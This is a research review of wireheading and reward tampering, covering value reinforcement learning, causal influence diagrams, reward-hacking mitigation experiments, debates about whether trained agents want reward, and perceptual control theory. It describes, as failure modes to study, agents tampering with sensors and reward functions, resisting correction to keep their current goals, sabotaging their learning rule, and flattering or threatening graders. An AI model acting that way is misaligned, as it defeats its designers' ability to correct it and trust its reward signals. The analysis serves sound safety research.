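The formula no longer contains the reward $r$. Altering the chess program's sensor would not change the position on the board, so the program would gain nothing by it. Hibbard draws a personal parallel with someone who foresees that methamphetamine would make them stop valuing their health and family, and who therefore has a reason, by their present values, not to start.

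This works only if the agent has an accurate model of the world. Hibbard accepts that, but argues that an agent with a bad model would first fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and Hutter raise the more serious problem of writing the utility function. This is hard for a vague aim like making people happy, and harder still if the agent's model of the world is stored in a neural network that its designers can't read.

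Their own proposal, value reinforcement learning, keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about a utility function the agent doesn't know. For example, a chess judge knows the true function and gives honest rewards, but the agent's sensors may distort them. The agent assigns each candidate function $u$ a probability, $C(u)$, and revises it when a reward arrives.

Treating the reward as evidence about the true utility function does not by itself stop a program from taking over its sensor. Suppose the program can bring about either a neutral result or a loss. Two candidate utility functions both score the neutral result as 0, but the first scores a loss as −1 and the second scores it as +1. The program correctly thinks the first is twice as likely. It could still lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Only the second function gives 1 for a loss, so the reading would make the program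 certain that the second function was the true one, and that it had achieved a utility of 1. The program would have arranged the evidence to favour a goal that was easier to satisfy, instead of doing well by its best guess about what matters.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions. For every state an action might lead to, the agent compares two forecasts. One is the probability of each reward that its sensors will report, $B(r\mid s)$. The other is the probability of each reward that an honest judge would give, calculated from its beliefs about the utility function, $C(r\mid s)$. It may take the action only if

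$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test. The sensor is certain to report 1, but the program thinks there is only a one-third chance that an honest judge would. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent then ranks its permitted actions by how well each would do under every candidate function, weighted by that function's probability:

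$$\sum_{u} C(u) \sum_{s} u(s)\,B(s\mid a)$$

The formula again contains no reward. A loss is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the program prefers the neutral result. It can still learn from the rewards it gets. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

In a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, the reward maximiser always went to a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only among states with accurate sensors.

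The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the two forecasts to agree whenever the sensors are working properly, and Everitt and Hutter don't know how much error would invalidate the result. In the simulation, they obtained suitable beliefs from two states where the sensors were known to work properly, but there were only a few candidate utility functions. The rule also doesn't exclude every distortion. A sensor jammed at 0 would pass the test after a neutral result, though the agent would have no motive to jam it.

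### The path through the reward function

An agent might also rewrite the rule that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out when it would have a reason to do so. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward, and even then it may not have one.

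*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes a closely related test, in which an agent has an incentive to intervene on a variable if it could get more utility by setting that variable at will.

Take the agent's first action $A_1$, the state that follows $S_2$, the reward function in force by then $\Theta_2$, and the reward $R_2$. Two chains lead from the action to the reward:

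$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

An agent uses the first chain when it pushes a diamond into the goal area. It uses the second chain, which creates the incentive to tamper, when it rewrites the reward function so that whatever is already in the goal area earns more reward.

The remedy is to replace the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$ with one from $\Theta_1$, the reward function in force when the agent makes its choice. The agent still predicts where each plan would lead, but it scores the result with $\Theta_1$. It can't influence $\Theta_1$, which was set before it acted, so the second chain is gone. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 proposal for agents that can rewrite their own code.

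When the agent has a second action to take, however, a longer chain appears:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The agent will choose $A_2$ using whatever reward function it has at that point. If someone changes the function, the agent's later actions will probably score worse by the present one. An agent that takes this into account has no reason to give itself a more generous reward function, but it has a reason to protect its present one, even from people who want to correct it. In the grid where the initial settings mistakenly favour rocks, the agent avoids the user and collects rocks.

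Everitt and colleagues describe a second version of the agent that plans as if its current reward function would keep guiding all its actions. Its planning diagram has no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a correction. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, who corrects its settings, and it then collects diamonds.

The drawback is that the agent plans using a false forecast of its own behaviour, so it might push rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out after a correction. It also does nothing to protect the reward function from accidents. Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

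Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that try to discover the right reward function, as in value reinforcement learning. Such an agent would go to a trustworthy user as soon as possible. But a strong incentive to learn what people want could lead it to interrogate them by force, and it might ignore a correction that it wrongly judged uninformative.

### When the inputs are false

Even if the agent has no reason to touch its reward function, the function still needs information about the world. Suppose it gets this from a camera. The agent can then raise its reward by another route:

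$$A_1 \to \text{how the camera shows the world} \to \text{picture} \to R_2$$

Judging plans by the present reward function does not stop an agent from faking that function's input. The function gives the same score to a picture of four diamonds whether they are real or fake, so a plan to add fake ones scores very well. An agent that relies on the same camera as the reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the information. It loses that reason if the reward function has its own camera.

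In principle, a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations could reward the agent only for following the intended route. In the grid with fake diamonds, that route is one step up, then right, then stop. But a designer who knew the right route could program the agent to take it directly.

A more promising answer is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world, as Hibbard proposed. An agent that adds fake diamonds to its view can later remove them, so it needs to know where the real ones are to predict what it will see. A reward function based on this belief can exclude the fakes.

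The reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be hard. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence in one possibility over another as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order to (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would now encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this might resist the training, just as the first kind of planner resisted correction. Everitt and colleagues show that the second kind avoids this problem too. The observations must also sometimes reveal the truth. If no possible observation could expose a fake diamond, a model could learn to predict observations without marking the diamond as fake.

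None of these designs would fix a badly chosen reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that wireheading, unlike other reward hacking, requires designs in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them.

### Trying it with agents that learn

For years, nobody had tested standard value-based learning agents that judge changes to themselves by their current values. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) did so by treating each new piece of experience as a possible change to the agent.

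If a reward differs enough from what the agent predicted, the method makes two copies of the agent's networks. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps. It then tries out both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's present reward model and values. For a run of $n$ steps, the score is

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

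Here $\hat R$ is the learned reward model and $Q$ is the learned value of the final state and action. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the copy that did not.

In one test, the agent was supposed to move a box up, but a faulty tile gave 5 points each time the agent pressed it. An ordinary learner kept pressing the tile, using moves that pushed the box down. The safeguarded agent already valued moving the box up, so it rejected experience that would have taught it to do the same. In another version, collecting the 5 points didn't interfere with the task, and the safeguarded agent accepted all its experience.

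Opryshko and colleagues tested agents in four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, with ten runs of each. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards, while the safeguarded agents did about as well on the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward. If the scores are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience is guaranteed never to lead to a policy more than $2\varepsilon$ worse than the one learned without it, but nothing ensures that $\varepsilon$ is small.

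The agents were helped by starting with experience that contained no hacking, without which they couldn't have told progress from cheating. For the grid worlds, this experience came from versions where cheating was impossible. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely set off the faulty reward. In most of the experiments, the method also had the advantage of testing policies in the true environment rather than in a learned model of it.

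In one of the grid worlds, which tests corrupted inputs, the agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. If the agent predicted a plan's results from this deluded view, judging the plan by its present values would not expose the trick. Opryshko and colleagues therefore gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket could not affect. Outside a grid world, a designer would have to find some other way to supply such a model.

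## Does an agent trained by temporal-difference learning come to want reward itself?

An ideal reward maximiser wants reward by definition, because it ranks its options by expected reward. But reward affects a trained agent through a learning rule, so what the agent pursues depends on what that rule has strengthened. An example of a learner with only two actions shows that a trained agent may or may not come to want reward itself.

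Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, which stores a value for each action. Work pays 1. Pressing a button connected to the reward signal pays 10. Nothing of value follows either action, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the update is

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + 0.2\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

The agent has worked many times and values work at 1. It has never pressed the button, which still has a value of 0. If it is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the higher value, it will keep working forever. Each time, the reward for work equals the agent's prediction, so the error is 0 and neither value changes.

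Now suppose the agent presses the button once by accident. The error is 10, so the button's value rises to 2, and the greedy agent presses it from then on. After ten presses, the button's value is about 8.9.

This learner's behavior therefore depends on how much it explores. If it picks an action at random on one step in ten, it has a 99% chance of pressing the button within 100 steps. If its designers stop the random choices before they connect the button, it never presses it. The size of the reward matters too. If the button gave a reward of 4, the first accidental press would raise the button's estimated value only to 0.8 and the agent would return to work, but a second would raise it to 1.44.

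Even the agent that keeps pressing the button doesn't want reward in any general sense. Suppose the button's value has reached 10, and someone moves the wire to a new button that the agent has never tried. An agent that wanted reward and knew about the wire would switch buttons. This agent presses the old button 11 more times, until its value drops below 1, and then goes back to work. It has stored values for the old button and for work, but it has no concept of reward.

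### Reward as a cause of habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that training will not usually produce agents that care mainly about reward. Turner defines an agent that optimises reward as one that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A person like this would choose the brain signal that pizza normally triggers over the pizza itself.

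When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, which may include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "seeing friends will be fun". Learning can strengthen the thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" only if the person had that thought and it contributed to the decision.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something to want. Suppose a person presses a button to update an AI each time it puts trash in a can, and the AI later works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. It may have a reason not to press it, since it can foresee becoming an agent that no longer puts trash away. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape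 the essay, thinks the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to keep anyone from changing its values rather than to get reward.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by comparing training to evolution, which selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

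Theorems also show that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward, but they assume a kind of exploration that is impossible in real life, where an agent that tried every action once would soon die. Turner points out that if the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it.

The Q-learner shows that this argument is weakest early in training, when an AI that hits the button by chance may become addicted to pressing it before it has any other values to protect. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it. Turner also accepts that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake, and expects trained agents to care about it to some extent.

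### The answer depends on the algorithm

Turner later specified that the essay was about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable if more reward than usual follows it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees even for these methods. In the comments on the essay, he argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they will bring reward tends to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour choosing actions for reward over time.

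Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns as brains do, replied there that an agent might come to like the task first, while doing the task still gets it the most reward. By the time it could get more by aiming at reward itself, it might avoid trying to, to keep its present goals. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward and task diverge only when the AI seizes control of the reward. But he argued that with human feedback the two nearly always differ a little, so an AI can nearly always gain something by working out what the human will approve of. Byrnes answered that other features of the training method could outweigh such small gains.

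Wei Dai suggested a more direct way for an agent to come to want reward. If a curious agent can see its reward as a number among its inputs, it might notice that the number depends on its behaviour and ask itself whether to try to increase it. Even if it first decided not to, training could shift its answer towards yes. Pope objected that the learning rule can't look ahead, and so can't favour an answer the agent has never tried. This is the same point as with the unpressed button, although a neural network may sometimes generalise to a new action from similar ones it has tried.

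*Physics of RL* (2026) models part of this dispute mathematically. In its toy model, a system can approach each training task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by using skills specific to that task. Either approach can eventually earn full reward. On a single task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts out more effective or if the system gets better at it quickly enough. When the training tasks are more varied, it can start out rarer and still come to dominate, because practicing it on one task also improves performance on the others.

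Turner had mentioned this possibility, noting that many different tasks could all strengthen thinking about reward, while each specific skill gets practice only on its own task. But the result follows from the model's assumptions. Its main simulations give reasoning about reward an initial advantage, and skill in one approach never improves skill in the other. *Physics of RL* calls for experiments before anyone takes its details seriously. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also finds that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first.

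In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes distinguishes whether an agent plans ahead from whether it treats its reward process as something it can change. Byrnes's example is an AI rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

| | It can change its reward process | It takes its reward process as given |
|---|---|---|
| It plans ahead | Plans to set its reward as high as possible and stop anyone from undoing this | Plans to force the user to exercise forever |
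| It does not plan ahead | Tampers a little by chance, and the reward strengthens the habit | Pressures the user a little by chance, and the reward strengthens the habit |

The Q-learner pressing its button belongs in the bottom-left cell. The AIs in the right-hand column never tamper with the reward signal, but they could do just as much harm.

A simple training method can also produce a network that does its own learning. The writer Gwern gives the example of two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If that is the left lever, a basic network with no inputs learns to choose it. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until more training slowly changes its weights. A network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as inputs, can learn a better strategy if the reward moves during training. It switches levers after perhaps five failures, without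 any change to its weights.

Gwern concludes that reward is the target of this second network. Unlike the Q-learner, it can follow the reward when it moves. But its training included many cases in which a lever stopped giving reward, and if the reward only ever moved to another lever, the network may never look for the wire.

Gwern and Turner also disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Gwern argues that it optimises reward because a long enough search would correct any error in those estimates. Such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, since a narrow win earns the same reward as a large one. Turner would agree if the search scored positions by the true reward, but thinks that in practice AlphaZero's play depends mostly on the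 learned estimates.

AlphaZero's search assigns reward for winning the simulated game. The search includes no moves that alter the computer it runs on, so searching more deeply would make AlphaZero better at chess without giving it a reason to wirehead.

The cognitive neuroscientist Seth Herd accepts much of Turner's argument for simple learners but not for capable agents that plan. In Herd's view, people pursue reward, but badly. Most say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life full of wonderful experiences. Herd suggests that when people roughly estimate their future reward, the vivid thought of the family they would leave behind outweighs everything else. A more rational agent would estimate its future reward more accurately and be more likely to enter the machine.

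This assumes that the agent's estimates would be accurate for an experience it had never had. An ideal maximiser's estimates would be, but a learner has to generalise from other experiences.

### A planner with learned desires

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) describes DEDRA ("desire-driven agent"), a planner that learns in this way. DEDRA has a model of the world and starts with no desires. The learning rule, which Byrnes pictures as a "little demon", adds and edits them. If DEDRA gives an event 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon reduces the desirability of whatever DEDRA was thinking about. The demon only tries to make the desires match the reward, without understanding the world or what the desires mean.

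DEDRA and the demon together form a system that tends towards more reward, but DEDRA does all the planning, based on its present desires. It can't look up how much reward an untried plan would bring. In TD learning terms, its desires are values and the demon uses the TD error.

DEDRA can desire anything it can think about, which may include its own reward signal. Byrnes distinguishes between a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward, other things being equal, and a strong one, where it wants nothing else. Nearly everyone likes to feel good and also cares about other things. Byrnes expects the same of DEDRA and gives three factors that affect how strong the drive will be.

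If credit goes mostly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to get much of it. If an agent finishes a task, sees a person press a button and then receives a reward, the sight of the button press gains value before the finished task does, just as the light gained value before the tone.

Timing seems to make the agent less likely to want the reward signal itself, but at least at first it also makes the agent more likely to want the button than the task. Timing is less of an obstacle to wanting the signal once the agent can plan, because the agent can then think about the signal before any reward arrives.

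Byrnes calls the next consideration "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. By then, candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the brain signals desirable. This effect, called blocking, protects DEDRA's early desires in the same way.

However, it protects them only if they predict the reward perfectly. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 for 90% of finished tasks and mistakenly gives nothing for the rest. The agent values a finished task at 0.9. It then learns to tell in advance which tasks the grader will approve. Suppose also that the agent's prediction of reward is the sum of the values of everything it has noticed, as in the TD account of blocking, and that the learning rate is 0.2.

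| Further tasks | Average value of finishing the task | Average value of expected approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each time the grader makes a mistake, the finished task loses value but expected approval doesn't, until approval has all the value. This supports Finnveden's objection, because even a fairly small number of errors can shift an agent's desires from the task to the grader's approval.

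The value need not move further, from approval to the signal. If approval has always led to the signal, the signal predicts nothing that approval doesn't already predict, so blocking keeps the value attached to approval. Such an agent might flatter or threaten the grader to get approval but have no interest in tampering with the wiring.

Byrnes is least sure of the remaining consideration, that learning may have a built-in bias towards simple functions of sensory input. The idea is based on the amygdala, a part of the brain that seems to make fairly simple predictions of this kind. Such a bias would make the agent less likely to want something abstract, like "the current in my reward circuit". But it would make the agent more likely to want reward if it could see its reward as a number on a screen, as in Wei Dai's example. Designers can reduce this risk by not showing the agent its reward.

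Blocking seems the strongest of the three reasons to expect the agent to desire things in the world, but it depends on the agent having seen few cases in which those things occurred without the reward, or the reward without them. Byrnes also suggests looking inside the agent for its concept of the reward signal and holding that concept's desirability at neutral. This would require a much better understanding of how such systems represent ideas.

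An agent with only a weak wireheading drive is not necessarily safe. Byrnes expects DEDRA would by default try to sabotage the demon to stop it from changing DEDRA's desires. People often don't mind if their taste in ice cream changes, but they would mind very much if something in their brain were gradually making them stop loving their children. DEDRA would resemble the planner described by Everitt and colleagues that protects its current reward function from correction.

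### Why don't most people take cocaine?

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) applies this model to a proposal by the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as profit, exam results or a user's heart rate. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write a reward of this kind that would make a powerful agent safe.

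Part of the difficulty is that a planner acts on its learned values, which can differ from the reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would be rewarding, but they have learned to give it a low value, and they act on that value. Some people with an addiction even change their own reward, for example by taking naltrexone for opioids. Most of us would approve, but a programmer whose AI rejected or altered its reward in this way would no longer know what the AI was going to do.

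In the comments on Byrnes's post, Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) asked why people hack some of their rewards and not others. A mathematician, for example, would probably refuse a drug that gave the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes replied that proving it is not a built-in reward. The built-in rewards are probably satisfied curiosity and the feeling of being admired, so what the mathematician accepts should depend on which of these is really being offered.

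| Offer | Byrnes's prediction |
|---|---|
| A pill that leads to a different important discovery and to real admiration | Accepts |
| A false memory of having found the proof | Refuses |
| The same good feeling without any discovery or admiration | Refuses, as with cocaine |
| The proof itself, told in secret, with all the credit | Some would accept |

These are guesses about what people would do, although they seem reasonable. Slepnev was not persuaded that learning within a lifetime could explain the refusals. An agent that learns only from reward should care about what it will feel, yet people choose between futures that would feel identical. In Slepnev's example, one button makes a rabbit disappear and another makes it disappear painfully. Most people would prefer one to the other, even though both buttons erase the memory of the choice.

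Slepnev also pointed out that an individual can't learn from mistakes if every mistake is fatal, although evolution can because it continues after one animal dies. Slepnev concluded that caring about the world has to come from evolution or from imitating others, rather than from the agent's own reward learning.

Byrnes agreed that evolution matters but thought it acts partly through the rewards it builds in. For example, a fear of heights is an inherited reward signal from which an animal learns to avoid cliffs in flexible ways. An idea can also seem good or bad as soon as a person thinks of it, without any forecast of later feelings. TD learning attaches desire to noticeable things that have tended to come just before reward, and these are usually things in the world.

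Byrnes describes an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. It will probably come to want the button pressed, and will take control of the button if it can. But it may not want to break open the wall and connect the wires behind the button, even if it has a drawer full of similar buttons and knows exactly how they work. Damaging the button would destroy what it currently values most. If it did connect the wires once, though, its values would change and it would want to do it again.

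Slepnev thought this balance was too delicate to rely on. A very simple agent would be satisfied with a video of someone pressing the button. A smarter one would want the real button, and an even smarter one would follow the wire to its own reward circuit. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in the video because no reward follows it, and doubted that anyone gets addicted to a drug just by understanding how it works.

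The Q-learning update supports Byrnes on that narrow point. The agent's value for an untried action doesn't change just because the action would yield a high reward. Planners are harder to predict because they can assign value to an action they have considered but never tried, if it resembles something they already value.

Herd's explanation of why people refuse drugs relies on this. Most people have heard that heroin feels wonderful, so Herd thinks they have already learned a high value for the experience. They refuse because they also foresee withdrawal, poverty and the other consequences of addiction. Someone who didn't think about those consequences might well accept. If this is right, understanding a drug can make it more attractive, and an agent offered a reward with no bad consequences might take it.

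The cocaine example doesn't show which of these accounts is right. Slepnev takes people's reluctance as evidence that learning from reward is not the whole story, while Byrnes takes it as evidence that learning from reward doesn't make people want cocaine. People who refuse the drug have also heard warnings, and they care what others think of them, which Byrnes counts as a built-in reward. A programmed agent may have neither reason to refuse. Byrnes's account also should not much reassure the agent's owner, because an agent that ignores the wire could still seize the button.

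### Changing the motive or changing the picture

Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish two forms of wireheading in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. In motivation hacking, an agent deliberately changes the system that decides what is worth doing. In representation hacking, it instead changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem closer to being met. For example, an agent that values fluffy rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

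In one thought experiment about motivation hacking, a person is offered a brain implant that makes every moment feel ecstatic and profound. It switches off for long enough each day for them to stay alive, and it has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. Someone who judged the offer by their present goals would refuse, because they would stop pursuing those goals once they had the implant, while someone who judged it by their total future reward would accept. Byrnes's DEDRA is more like the person who refuses, although its desires came from reward.

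Herd and colleagues are not sure that agents like DEDRA would always refuse. People have often discovered new pleasures, and those experiences may have made the idea of a new pleasure attractive in itself, as a very general learned reinforcer. Someone who has never seen such an implant could therefore want it based only on their present values. This is a serious problem for Byrnes's argument, because no accident with the implant is needed. It would matter less for an agent that had learned only narrow tasks and never formed such a general idea.

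Herd has a broader theory that most human preferences are the values stored in the brain's critic, which learns to attach value to increasingly abstract ideas. On this theory, when someone says they value freedom, the thought of freedom would trigger dopamine much as the thought of food does in a hungry person. The evidence is indirect, because most of the precise recordings come from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead, and no one has comparable recordings of people thinking about abstract ideas.

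The theory also seems to make representation hacking very easy. If the thought of freedom is rewarding, a person could just think about it. Herd answers that the critic learns to tell imagining from doing, because imagined rewards don't lead to real ones. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat will still be hungry in the evening, and the daydream will lose some of its value. One commenter doubted that this would be enough, and thought such an open-ended critic would be too easy to short-circuit. Herd's correction depends on hunger, a built-in signal that daydreaming can't satisfy. An artificial agent whose rewards all came from its own judgments would have nothing similar to correct it.

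Preventing learned values altogether would create a different danger. Herd and colleagues point out that an agent's concepts change as it learns. A fixed instruction to make people happy could come to mean something terrible if the agent's idea of happiness changed. In people, learned values can reduce the effect of such changes. For example, a Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor because they have come to value helping for its own sake.

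| Design | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas can gain value by predicting reward | Values can survive a change in beliefs | Goals can drift, and the agent may hack its motives or its picture of the world |
| Only fixed goals have value | Goals don't drift, and there is less reason to hack them | A change in concepts can change what the goals mean |

Judging every option by fixed goals would also be slow, because the agent would have to predict the full result of each action and perhaps of each line of thought. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which stored values guide the agent's thinking, but the agent must predict an action's full consequences before taking it. The agent could then find the idea of rewriting its motives attractive and still reject the plan, provided it judged the result by the goals it had before the rewrite.

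## What does perceptual control theory say about wireheading?

The agents discussed so far all learn from reward, even those that end up with other goals. Perceptual control theory (PCT) does without reward and value, and explains behaviour by control loops like the bather's in the shower. The PCT literature is mainly about movement, animal learning and therapy, so the theory's implications for wireheading mostly have to be derived from its equations.

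### A thermostat with a false sensor

Powers describes a single loop with four equations:

$$p = K_i Q_i \qquad\quad e = r - p$$

$$Q_o = K_o\,e \qquad\quad Q_i = K_f Q_o + K_d D$$

In a thermostat, $Q_i$ is the temperature of the room and $p$ is the sensor's reading. The error $e$ is the reference $r$ minus the reading, and it determines the heater's output, $Q_o$. The room's temperature depends on that output and on a disturbance $D$, such as the weather. The $K$s are constants that convert one quantity into the next. Three of them multiplied together give the loop gain, $G = K_i K_o K_f$, which measures how strongly a signal affects itself on its way round the loop. Solving the equations gives

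$$p = \frac{G}{1+G}\,r + \frac{K_i K_d D}{1+G}$$

Suppose the reference is 20 degrees, the room would be at 15 without heating, the sensor is accurate and the gain is 99. The reading and the room both settle at 0.99 × 20 + 15/100 = 19.95. The small remaining error keeps the heater on. If colder weather would put the unheated room at 10, the heated room drops only to 19.90. With a gain of 4, the room would have settled at 19 in the milder weather.

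If the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, it shows exactly 20 in the unheated room. The error is then zero, so the heater stays off and the room stays at 15. The loop is doing slightly better, as measured by its error, than it did with an accurate sensor.

This loop still responds to the weather. If the room would be at 10 without heating, the heater comes on and holds it at 14.95. With a sensor stuck at 20, the heater would not respond to the cold, and the room could freeze.

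*Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on how the brain regulates the body, points out that a system has access to the quantity it controls only through perception. A false perception therefore satisfies the system even when it is working correctly.

Researchers who suspected that beavers build dams partly to quieten the sound of running water played that sound through a loudspeaker. The beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker, although this did not improve any dam. Powers uses this experiment to illustrate PCT's main experimental method, the test for the controlled variable, in which the experimenter disturbs a quantity and sees whether the animal cancels the disturbance. A beaver that controlled only the sound would ignore a silent leak, but Powers thinks beavers control other perceptions too.

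A false sensor reading can leave the room cold, and so can turning the reference down or cutting the wire that carries the error to the heater.

| What has changed | Reading | Reference | Error signal at the heater | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 19.95 |
| The sensor reads 5 degrees high | 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| The reference is 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| The wire is missing | 15 | 20 | 0 | 15 |

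### Where references come from

A person sets a thermostat's reference temperature, but in an animal, according to Powers, higher control systems set the references of lower ones. The knee-jerk reflex, for example, resists disturbances to the leg. Powers says that the brain moves the leg by changing the reflex's reference, which makes the reflex move the leg, so the brain doesn't have to switch the reflex off first.

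The same arrangement repeats at higher levels. A visitor who wants to see Aunt Mary open the door needs to hear the bell, which requires feeling a finger on the button, which in turn requires having an arm in the right place. Powers proposes eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to "system concepts" such as physics or the self, but calls them tentative.

People have to learn some references, such as the one for the feel of a doorbell, and Powers explains this learning with a process called reorganisation. An organism inherits reference levels for certain "intrinsic" variables, such as core temperature. If one of these variables stays away from its reference level, the organism's control systems begin to change at random. They keep changing until the variable returns to that level, and the organisation they have reached by then persists.

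Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, describes a faster form of random change, borrowed from the bacterium *E. coli*, which can't steer towards food. It swims in one direction and then tumbles, which points it in a random new one. It delays the next tumble if the food is getting more concentrated, and tumbles at once if the food is getting less concentrated. In the same way, the strengths of a control system's connections can drift in one direction while its error falls, and switch to a random new direction when the error rises. In one two-dimensional model, this was 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping at random.

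Powers also simulated an arm with 14 control systems, each of which at first affected all 14 joint angles, so there were 196 connections to adjust. By the end, most of the unwanted connections had disappeared and each system controlled its own joint without disturbing the others. This worked even when each system adjusted itself using only its own error.

### When would a controller fool itself?

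An ordinary thermostat's error drives only the heater, so someone has to tamper with the thermostat from outside to produce a false reading. A controller that reorganises could produce one by itself. Suppose a thermostat of this kind is set to 20 degrees and could learn to switch on a lamp beside its sensor. If the heater breaks down and the room stays at 15, the error persists and the thermostat's connections start to change at random. A change that switches on the lamp can bring the reading up to 20. The error then disappears and the changes stop, although the room is still at 15.

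If the heater works, the error is only 0.05, which is too small to trigger much change and leaves the lamp almost nothing to improve. No false reading can improve on a true one that already matches the controller's reference. On this reasoning, a controller that is failing is much more likely to falsify its own reading than one that is succeeding. The Q-learner, by contrast, abandoned its task after one accidental press because the button gave more reward.

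An agent could also wirehead by planning. A higher system that controls the temperature reading on a dial could set reference values for the lower systems that move the hand, so that the hand holds a match under the sensor. If the higher system instead controls the perception of being warm, that perception probably also depends on signals from the skin, so the match would leave much of the error uncorrected. An agent has to falsify more inputs when the perception it controls combines many independent ones.

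Intrinsic variables, which are bodily states such as blood glucose, are a further obstacle to wireheading. In Powers's model, the reorganising system responds to the effects of behaviour on these variables rather than to sensory perceptions. A hungry person could control the sight of a well-stocked table by looking at a picture of one, but their blood glucose would remain low and reorganisation would continue.

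An electrode or a drug could get past this obstacle by acting directly on the intrinsic signals. In a March 2013 email, Powers considered whether the reorganising system might simply reduce error signals "without regard to what they mean". If so, removing the wire in the thermostat would fully achieve its goal.

### Intrinsic variables and primitive reinforcers

An intrinsic variable in PCT has a role partly similar to that of a primitive reinforcer in temporal-difference (TD) learning, since both are innate and both make an organism learn. A learned reference corresponds loosely to a learned reinforcer. The organism acquired the reference because controlling that perception helped keep its intrinsic variables near their own references.

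TD learning and PCT disagree about when learning should happen. If a starving rat has correctly learned that no food will come, its predictions are accurate, so its TD error is zero and it learns nothing more. But its intrinsic error is very large, so according to PCT it should be reorganising as fast as it can.

A learned reference is a setting that a higher system can raise or lower from moment to moment, and unlike a TD value, it doesn't propagate back to earlier cues. It should also fade under different conditions. In TD learning, the tone loses its value once food stops following it, even if the rat has eaten well elsewhere. In PCT, a well-fed rat's system for producing the tone would stay intact until some error persisted, although hunger might no longer activate it.

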